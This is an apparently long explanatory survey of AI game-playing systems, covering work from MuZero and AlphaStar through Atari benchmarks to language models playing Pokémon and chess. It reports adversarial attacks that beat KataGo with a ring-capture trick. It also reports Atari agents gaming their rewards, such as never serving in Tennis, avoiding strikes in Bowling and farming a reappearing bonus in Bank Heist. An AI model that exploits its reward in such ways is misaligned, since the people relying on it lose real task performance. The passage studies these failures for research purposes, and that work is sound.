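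MuZero's working copy of the game still enforced the rules and listed the legal moves in the current position. MuZero could learn what happened after a move by making it many times. It therefore solved a different problem from CadiaPlayer, which was given the rules but had almost no time to practise. Neither program could learn a simple game by watching a few rounds and joining in, as people often can.

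These programs also needed a huge amount of practice. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. Someone who played 20 games a day for 60 years would play about 440,000, or about a hundredth as many. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this counts heavily against AlphaZero, although it plays far better than any person.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Chess and Go players can see the whole board and take turns. In the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, much of the map is hidden, all players act at once, and the benefit of a decision may not appear until many minutes later. OpenAI and DeepMind chose these games partly because these features make them more like real situations.

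In *Dota 2*, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one character. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team. It lost to professionals in August 2018, but in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

The matches used a restricted version of *Dota 2*. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so its human opponents had to choose from those too. Neither side could use items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written code decided which items OpenAI Five bought and in what order. Instead of looking at a screen, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game at each step. By the time it beat OG, it had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

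OpenAI Five's results show that self-play can produce teamwork and long-term planning at a professional level. Its opponents could not choose heroes unfamiliar to it, so the matches did not test whether it could adapt to them as professionals do.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. These matches used a single map and only one of the game's three races, or playable sides. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. One of the two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a version that had to use the camera.

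DeepMind then made the conditions fairer by giving the final version of AlphaStar a camera view and limiting how fast it could act. This version played all three races on the official European server, where DeepMind reported in October 2019 that it ranked above 99.8% of active players. This was a stronger result than the January matches, although it fell short of beating the world's best players. Like AlphaZero, the final AlphaStar was several trained networks, in its case one for each race.

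AlphaStar learned first from nearly a million human games. It then trained in a league that included programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. DeepMind did this because a program that only plays itself can get stuck, for example by learning to beat its current strategy while losing the ability to beat an older one.

### The attack on KataGo

Go programs were mostly trained without such a league, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a serious weakness in them. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

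The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When searching ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

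The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to end the game by passing before KataGo had removed them. Under the strict rules KataGo was using, the territory containing those stones did not count for KataGo. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues prevented this exploit by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker against the corrected version.

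This attacker won by capturing stones. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any person. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

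The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

### Why the trick works and how people used it

The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo could usually save the ring by responding early, but it doesn't. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often falls sharply only one move before the ring is captured, when it is too late to save it.

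Wang and colleagues traced part of the mistake to one layer of KataGo's network. They compared a position containing a ring with the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. A few parts of that layer responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against the trick changed the same parts. These results show roughly where the error arises, but not why KataGo learned to make it.

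People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

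Wang and colleagues' method requires a copy of the program that plays an enormous number of games without learning from them. Nobody can test a human champion this way, so it is impossible to say whether people have comparable weaknesses. But Pelrine's wins are hard to dismiss on these grounds, since he needed only game records. An amateur can also see that the ring is in danger, so KataGo's superhuman results in ordinary games did not show that it had mastered everything an amateur knows about Go.

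### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. This worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that a version from May 2023 beat it in 94% of games without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the same version playing with search.

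In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they built a new Go program using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made KataGo bad at judging large groups.

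All three failed against newly trained attackers that used some form of the ring trick. The table includes figures from the original paper and from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the repair study.

| Go program | Positions it examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with extra practice (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
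| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with extra practice (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program using a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the version from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Each repair also worked well against the attacks it was designed for, but the protection did not generalise. A program that had learned to handle one ring could still lose to the next, although to a person the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

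Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, which they called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule forbids.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that practises only against itself sees the positions it tends to create, and it may never learn to exploit its own mistakes. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, as AlphaStar did, but they did not test this. The computing power needed to find attacks is an obstacle. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, describes a faster method that searches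 directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an attacker.

KataGo has since added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Based on the evidence from 2024, this change should improve KataGo's ordinary play but will not remove the weakness by itself.

### A professional against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds for each move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

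Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4½ points. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that he won the third by 11½. He planned to avoid fights and simplify the position, so that KataGo would have few chances to win back the points it had given him. He did not rely on the ring trick. Many observers had thought winning even one game would be a success.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and players who copied him had already beaten it. Shin's result is better evidence of KataGo's lead in ordinary play. With 20 seconds per move, KataGo seems to be somewhat less than two stones stronger than the best human player. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, won while giving KataGo nine stones because he knew one kind of position that it misjudged.

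## Learning Atari and other video games from the screen

KataGo receives each position as a grid of stones, and OpenAI Five received thousands of numbers describing the state of *Dota 2*. A person playing a video game sees a moving picture and has to work out which shapes matter. A program that learns from the same picture has to learn this as well as how to play.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

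The standard test of this kind uses the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that imitates the console on a modern computer. The software produces 60 pictures per second of play, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The learning program selects one of 18 actions, made up of the nine joystick positions with and without the button pressed. The software also tracks the game's score and sends each change to the learning program as a reward.

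Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari because its games are varied and independent companies designed them to challenge people, not to suit a researcher's method. They adjusted their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others picked at random from the suitable titles, a setup similar to the 2012 roadmap's video-game scenario. They split the games this way to expose methods that do well only on the games used to adjust them, and one of theirs did reasonably well on the first five but much worse on the rest.

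As with AlphaZero, only the learning method has to be general. Researchers start it from scratch on each game, so after 50 games they have 50 separate players.

The methods of 2012 were weak. They beat crude strategies, such as pressing buttons at random or holding down one button throughout, in only 40 of the 55 games. In *Tennis*, the best strategy anyone found was to never serve, which avoided losing points.

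### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, was the first method to play many of these games well. Mnih and colleagues described the full version in *Nature* in 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It works as follows:

1. The program shrinks the latest four pictures to small grey images and feeds them to a neural network. It needs several because a single picture of *Breakout* does not show which way the ball is moving.
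2. The network outputs one number for each joystick action. The number estimates how much reward the program will collect from now on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Sometimes it acts at random, so that it can discover something better. It begins by acting entirely at random and gradually reduces this to one action in ten.
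4. It stores what happened in a memory of its last million experiences.
5. It repeatedly draws a random handful of experiences from this memory and uses them to correct the network's estimates.

The random draws matter because successive pictures are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to whatever was on the screen at the time. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without random draws.

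The correction in the last step follows a rule called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- **s** is the situation on the screen and **a** is the action the program took.
- **Q(s, a)** is the estimated future reward for taking that action in that situation.
- **r** is the reward that followed immediately.
- **s′** is the next situation, and **max Q(s′, a′)** is the estimate for the best action available there.
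- **γ** (gamma) is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. DQN used 0.99.
- **α** (alpha) sets how far each correction goes.

Suppose the network gives "move left" a value of 5 in some situation in *Breakout*. The program moves left, breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and reaches a situation whose best action has a value of 6. This suggests that moving left was worth 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, so the estimate of 5 was 1.94 too low. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is about 5.19. Over many such corrections, value spreads backwards from the reward to the moves that led to it.

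Changing a network's connections to correct its estimate for one situation also shifts its estimates for others, so it cannot overwrite a single entry as in the formula. To keep learning stable, DQN calculated the value of the next situation with an older copy of the network, which it updated only occasionally. It also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work in games with very different scoring.

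Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games, with about 38 days' worth of play on each. DQN reached at least 75% of the human score on 29 of them. *Learning to Play* mistakenly says it reached human-level play on all 49. DQN was superb at *Breakout* but made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points.

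### How the scores are put on one scale

A score of 400 is very good in *Breakout* and very poor in many other games. To compare results across games, researchers use the human-normalised score:

100% × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalised score is 0% for random play and 100% for the human tester. In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was 100% × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%.

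Scores this high can distort an average. Here are two imaginary programs on five games:

| Game | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000% | 130% |
| 2 | 60% | 120% |
| 3 | 50% | 110% |
| 4 | 40% | 105% |
| 5 | 0% | 105% |
| **Mean** | **430%** | **114%** |
| **Median** | **50%** | **110%** |

Program A has a much higher mean, but it beats the human baseline in only one game, while Program B beats it in all five. The median, or middle score, is a better summary here. But it can hide very low scores, since Program B's median would stay at 110% even if it scored nothing in games 4 and 5.

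The mean and median differ in the same way in real results. Rainbow, a 2017 program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a mean of about 800% and a median of about 200%. Researchers have since added other summaries. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which tests a new method on ten hard Atari games, reports four of them, including the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

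### Agent57

By 2019 the best programs had very high average scores but still failed completely at a handful of games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) attributes these failures to two problems. First, in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward, and random button-pressing almost never produces that sequence. Second, some rewards come long after the actions that earned them. In *Skiing* the reward comes only at the end of the run, when the program learns how long it took, including five penalty seconds for each gate it missed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, a penalty 1,000 actions away has almost no effect on the estimate for the turn that caused it. A factor of 0.9999 preserves about 90% of the penalty's weight but makes learning unstable in many other games.

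Agent57, also from DeepMind, simultaneously learned 32 ways of playing each game, which differed in their discount and in the size of the bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A separate part of the program tracked which of the 32 was earning the most points and used it more often, but still tried the others occasionally. The General Game Playing programs divided their time between moves in much the same way. In *Skiing*, Agent57 soon settled on a very high discount. In some other games, it began with ways of playing that favored exploration and near-term points, then moved to ones that gave more weight to later points.

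Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Badia and colleagues compare it with MuZero, which looks ahead with tree search:

| Measure | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean if no game counts for more than 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 57 |

MuZero looks better on the first two measures, although it did no better than random play in *Venture*. The last two rows are more useful for judging breadth.

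Agent57's result is weaker evidence of breadth than it would have been in 2012, because researchers had since spent years studying the same games. Badia and colleagues used ten of the hardest games to measure each of their improvements. They also took each game's score from the best point in training.

### What "human-level" means on Atari

The human baseline comes largely from Mnih and colleagues. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. "Human-level" on Atari therefore means about as good as a capable player who is new to the game.

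In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared programs with world records instead of the tester's scores. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400%, or 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score. They rescaled the results so that the record counted as 100%. Their best program, an improved version of Rainbow, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in only four of 58 games.

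World records are a very demanding standard because each is the best result among a huge number of players, sometimes achieved after hours at a single game. A program that falls short of them may still play as well as an ordinary person. But the comparison does show that the programs of 2019 had not surpassed the best human play at most Atari games. Later methods did better. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) uses the number of records broken as a measure, and its own method broke 22.

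The baseline is also closer to the best possible score in some games than in others. In *Skiing* the tester scored −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect player would get only 108%. A program that gets 105% is nearly flawless at *Skiing*, but one that gets 105% in another game may be far below the best human players.

Toromanoff and colleagues watched their programs fail and traced some of the failures to the training set-up. In *Bowling*, the program avoided strikes and knocked down pins a few at a time. A perfect game brings a single reward of 300 at the end, but every reward counted as 1 in training, so many small rewards were worth more. In *Bank Heist*, the program found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level and spent the rest of the game collecting it. In *River Raid*, it shot fuel tanks for the points and soon ran out of fuel, whereas a person recognises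 a fuel tank and flies over it to fill up.

Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. The emulated console responds the same way every time, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that research groups were evaluating their programs in very different ways. It recommended that the software sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the program chose, which spoils a memorised sequence. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under this and the other recommended rules, its median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%, a drop nearly as large as its advantage over DQN.

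### How much play the programs need

The tester had two hours of practice. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within five billion frames, which is more than two and a half years of continuous play on each game. *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

In 2022 DeepMind cut this sharply. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a descendant of Agent57 that passed the baseline on all 57 games in about 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. The game *Alien* shows how closely skill depends on practice. The table combines figures from several papers:

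| Player | Play on *Alien* | Score | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program from 2026 limited to two hours | 1.85 hours | 1,205 | 15% |
| Human tester | About 2 hours | 7,128 | 100% |
| MEME | 39 days | 41,049 | About 590% |
| Agent57 | 193 days | 3,094 | About 42% |
| Agent57 | 48 years | 252,890 | About 3,640% |

The first row comes from a test called Atari 100k, which measures sample efficiency by giving every program the same small amount of practice. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the test has 26 games, and the program may take 100,000 actions in each, which last 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours.

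Progress on this test has been fast. In 2021 EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109%, so it beat the tester in more than half of the games after about the same amount of practice. However, earlier methods could already learn the test's 26 games, which leave out *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Skiing* and several others that held up progress for years.

Results still vary widely from game to game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares four methods, and the best of them reaches 15% of the human baseline in *Alien* and 16% in *Amidar*. In *Boxing*, DreamerV3, a program from Google DeepMind, scores 82 points to the human tester's 12. No method is best in every game. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 scores 398 in *Bank Heist* and 10 in *Breakout*, while the paper's own newer method scores 35 in *Bank Heist* and 17 in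 *Breakout*.

Learning from two hours of play also takes much more than two hours of computing, because these programs go over each experience many times. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* compares three methods that took between 17 and 75 hours on one graphics card to learn *Breakout*.

The comparison with the tester is not quite fair to the programs, which start with no prior knowledge. A person knows before the first game that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, and the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes such prior knowledge into account. By that definition, the best programs that learn from two hours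 of play are closer to people than their scores suggest, but a machine without this knowledge is still at a disadvantage in any new game.

### Changed games and new levels

Researchers usually test an Atari program on the same game it was trained on. In the 2017 paper *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a leading reinforcement learning program on *Breakout* and then tested it, without further training, on altered versions of the game. One version had the paddle slightly higher on the screen, and another had a wall in the middle. A person would hardly notice the first change, but the program's score collapsed.

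The researchers' own system coped much better. It learned rules of cause and effect about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a paddle, and used them to plan. However, the researchers gave it the objects and their positions instead of the screen image, which spared it much of the difficulty of learning from pictures.

OpenAI's Procgen benchmark (Cobbe and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of test systematic. It consists of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so researchers can produce a practically unlimited number. A system practises on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones with the same rules and kinds of object. Systems that practised on only a few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 practice levels before the gap closed.

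In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues arranged the practice levels in a fixed order, as most Atari games do. The system got steadily further through the sequence, but its play on levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These results make it hard to treat an Atari score as evidence of understanding. A program that scores 1,000% at *Breakout* may have learned how balls bounce or just what to do with this particular layout, and the score would be the same either way. The Procgen results are also somewhat encouraging, because programs that practiced with enough variety could handle new levels.

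### DreamerV3 in Minecraft

*Minecraft* creates a new world for each game, so a player cannot memorise the map. In 2025 Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that DreamerV3 had learned to find diamonds there with no human games to copy. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground.

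Like MuZero, DreamerV3 turns its input into an internal code and learns to predict how actions change that code and what reward follows. It then trains inside this learned model, called a world model, by trying imagined sequences of actions and making those that lead to reward more likely. One second of real play can supply many imagined sequences, so DreamerV3 needs less real play than DQN did. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari to controlling simulated robots, whereas earlier methods often needed adjustment for each new kind of task.

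Every DreamerV3 run found at least one diamond in Minecraft within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time, while experienced players can find one in half an hour. The researchers made the task easier. They rewarded the program for each of 12 milestones on the way, such as the first wooden pickaxe. They also let it craft an item with a single action instead of arranging the ingredients in a menu, and made blocks break faster than normal. Even so, DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds without human examples, and it did so in worlds it had not seen.

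A team of language models has since gone much further in *Minecraft*, though not by playing from the screen. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's model the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The models controlled their characters directly by writing 2,783 small programs for a software library called Mineflayer, and they killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They played on the Easy setting and died 605 times, which a beginner could hardly do in that time. Nobody had trained them for this task, but they could draw on the great deal that people have written about *Minecraft*, whereas DreamerV3 had to discover everything by playing.

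### One agent for many 3D games

The Atari method trains a separate agent for each game. The most direct evidence about range comes from single agents that play many games and then try ones they have not seen before. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is a version of the company's Gemini language model trained further on gameplay. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that sees the screen as a player does, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "gather wood". The agent learned mostly from recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer could check.

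In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. The time limits helped it, since some tasks allowed only three seconds and people often ran out of time. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is built on completed 3.2% of the tasks, and a larger one 7.0%, although both could presumably have explained in words what to do.

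The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on two games kept out of its training, *ASKA*, in which the player builds a Viking village, and *Minecraft*. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points above its predecessor's in each. In *Minecraft*, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, such as mining coal or fighting a zombie, while its predecessor did so in only two. People who knew other video games but not these succeeded in about 32% of a sample of tasks in *ASKA* and 19% in *Minecraft*. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player.

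That comparison covers only people's first attempts. The researchers excluded later ones because a person picks up the game within two or three tasks and is no longer a newcomer. This is sensible for measuring a starting point, but it leaves out people's ability to learn quickly, which is what most separates them from these systems. SIMA 2 can also improve at *ASKA*, but through repeated rounds of training in which Gemini scores its attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2's scores approached and sometimes passed those of human players.

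Learning to play also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. It scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower in mathematics and about 20% lower in science. The drop in science is significant for an agent meant to be general, although the researchers call all these losses modest.

Other groups have used many more games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games. On games the agent had not seen, this training improved success rates by up to 52% compared with starting from scratch. That is a relative improvement, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate from 25% to 38%, for example.

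Lumine 2 has finished longer games from the screen than any other single agent. Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Lumine 2* that the agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games and completed the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours. Faisal (2026) writes in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that the average player takes about 27.3 hours, and that the agent is built on a fairly small open language model from Alibaba. The agent runs in real time on one high-end graphics card, shared with the game.

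Lumine 2 also finished *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that was not in its training. The expansion has a new story and new places but mostly the same controls and rules, so finishing it is more like playing new levels in Procgen than learning a new game. Playing games it had never seen, such as *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*, was a harder test. Tan and colleagues report hours of meaningful progress in these games but no completed story. *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the makers of *Genshin Impact*, which Lumine 2 also plays, so some of its conventions may have been familiar.

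Moving and aiming, which the untrained Gemini models could not do, are no longer Lumine 2's main difficulty. Tan and colleagues attribute its recurring failures to problems with memory and with learning from recent events in the game. The agent keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and another that goes back several minutes. It therefore cannot use something it learned in the first hour, such as an enemy's weakness to fire, in the tenth hour as a human player could, unless the game shows it that information again.

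## Language models playing chess, Pokémon and other known games

SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 learned from recordings of people playing. General-purpose language models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT have had no such training, as far as outsiders know, but their training text contains a lot about popular games. A model that has never played *Pokémon* can explain how to beat the first opponent, but it also needs a harness to play the game.

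### One turn of Pokémon

In a *Pokémon* game, the player explores a region, catches and trains creatures, and wins badges by beating eight "gym leaders" before facing the champion. The game mostly pauses until the player acts, so a model does not need to respond quickly.

Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, describes a very simple harness in full. Hu had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of *Pokémon FireRed*. One turn went like this:

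1. The harness took a screenshot, doubled its size, and sent it to the model along with the model's own notes and the question of what to do next.
2. The model described the screen, stated a plan and chose a tool. It had only two, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting its notes. To walk along a corridor, it might press "up" five times.
3. The harness pressed the buttons and waited for the picture to stop changing.
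4. It took a new screenshot, which the model compared with what it had expected.

Every 20 turns the model wrote a summary, and the harness deleted everything except the summary and the notes. Early on, the character walked into a ledge and could not go north. The model searched along the ledge, found a gap, and wrote in its notes that ledges can only be crossed downwards. The note remained after dozens of deletions, and the model had no more trouble with ledges in that run. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

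Other harnesses help much more. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that read facts about the screen from the game's memory and gave them to the model as text. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), a second copy of Gemini criticised the play every 25 turns. Other copies, with specialised instructions, planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles.

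Harness labels don't reliably indicate how much help a model gets. Hu examined nine open-source harnesses and found that some advertised as using only the screen also gave the model its coordinates from the game's memory. Only one of the nine gave the model screenshots alone.

### The Pokémon runs of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at *Pokémon Red*. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the model needed an overlay on the picture, had to work out its position again after every move, and could not tell when the character had bumped into a tree. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how Claude woke up at a healing centre near a cave and wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave. A more promising run got stuck in an endless loop because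 Claude did not realise that it had to talk to a character called Bill.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025. The run took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Zhang kept changing the harness along the way to deal with difficulties. A second run, with a slightly newer version of the model and a fixed harness, took 406.5 hours. In August, GPT-5 completed *Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

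In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had beaten *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots. Fable 5 took just over 50 hours, according to an update on *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a page on the forum LessWrong, which estimates that an average person would need about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol has also completed *FireRed* from screenshots alone, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

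| Model | Game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Red* | Text from the game's memory, navigation tool | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | Text from memory and planning tools, changed along the way | Finished in 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | The final version of the same harness | Finished in 406.5 hours |
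| GPT-5 | *Red* | Extensive | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | Light, with a tool for zooming in | Finished in 325 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | *FireRed* | Extensive | Finished in about 51 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | Screenshots only | Finished in just over 50 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *FireRed* | Screenshots only | Finished; OpenAI gives no time |

These results are hard to compare. One "step" may include several button presses, and the hours taken depend partly on how fast a company's computers produce text. Even Claude's harness changed between models. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that *Pokémon* is not a rigorous benchmark because it takes too long and costs too much to run. But *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* considers the Claude runs the best test of the underlying model, because rival harnesses gave more help.

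Fable 5 had less help than earlier Claude models and finished sooner, so a better harness cannot explain its improvement. Anthropic has not published the harness or the number of attempts, but Hu's run supports at least the claim that Fable 5 had less help.

### Giving every model the same harness

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure the model and the harness separately. They used the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym leader. Average players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner among the testers took 18 minutes.

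With a harness that provided route-finding, memory and specialised helpers, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but its runs took between 6 and 21 hours. Without a harness, leading models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. Harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code, did not work well either, because the models lost track of their progress.

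An associated competition received 22 valid entries for this task. The winner took 40 minutes with a hybrid method in which a language model divided the task into steps and wrote a small program for each. A neural network learned to imitate the programs, then improved by reinforcement learning. The fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes, close to the average person's time.

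The competition also included battles between teams of *Pokémon*, in which each side hides part of its team. Programs trained for these battles clearly beat the language models, and the best approached the level of top human players. Results on standard tests were a poor guide to how well a language model would do. Two underlying factors accounted for 91% of the variation in models' scores on 49 other benchmarks, but only 27% of the variation in their battle results. A high average on written tests therefore does not guarantee good play, but Karten and colleagues go too far when they call battling "nearly orthogonal" to those benchmarks, since they compared only 16 models and one benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with battle results.

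### Chess and Kaggle's Game Arena

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, where language models play each other, starting with chess. The models received only text and had no tools, and nothing checked their moves. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition of eight models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement saying that the models did not yet play games very well.

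A short knockout contest involves a lot of luck, so the official ranking comes from games between every pair of models. Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but the organisers later put the number at more than 40. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking by February 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models.

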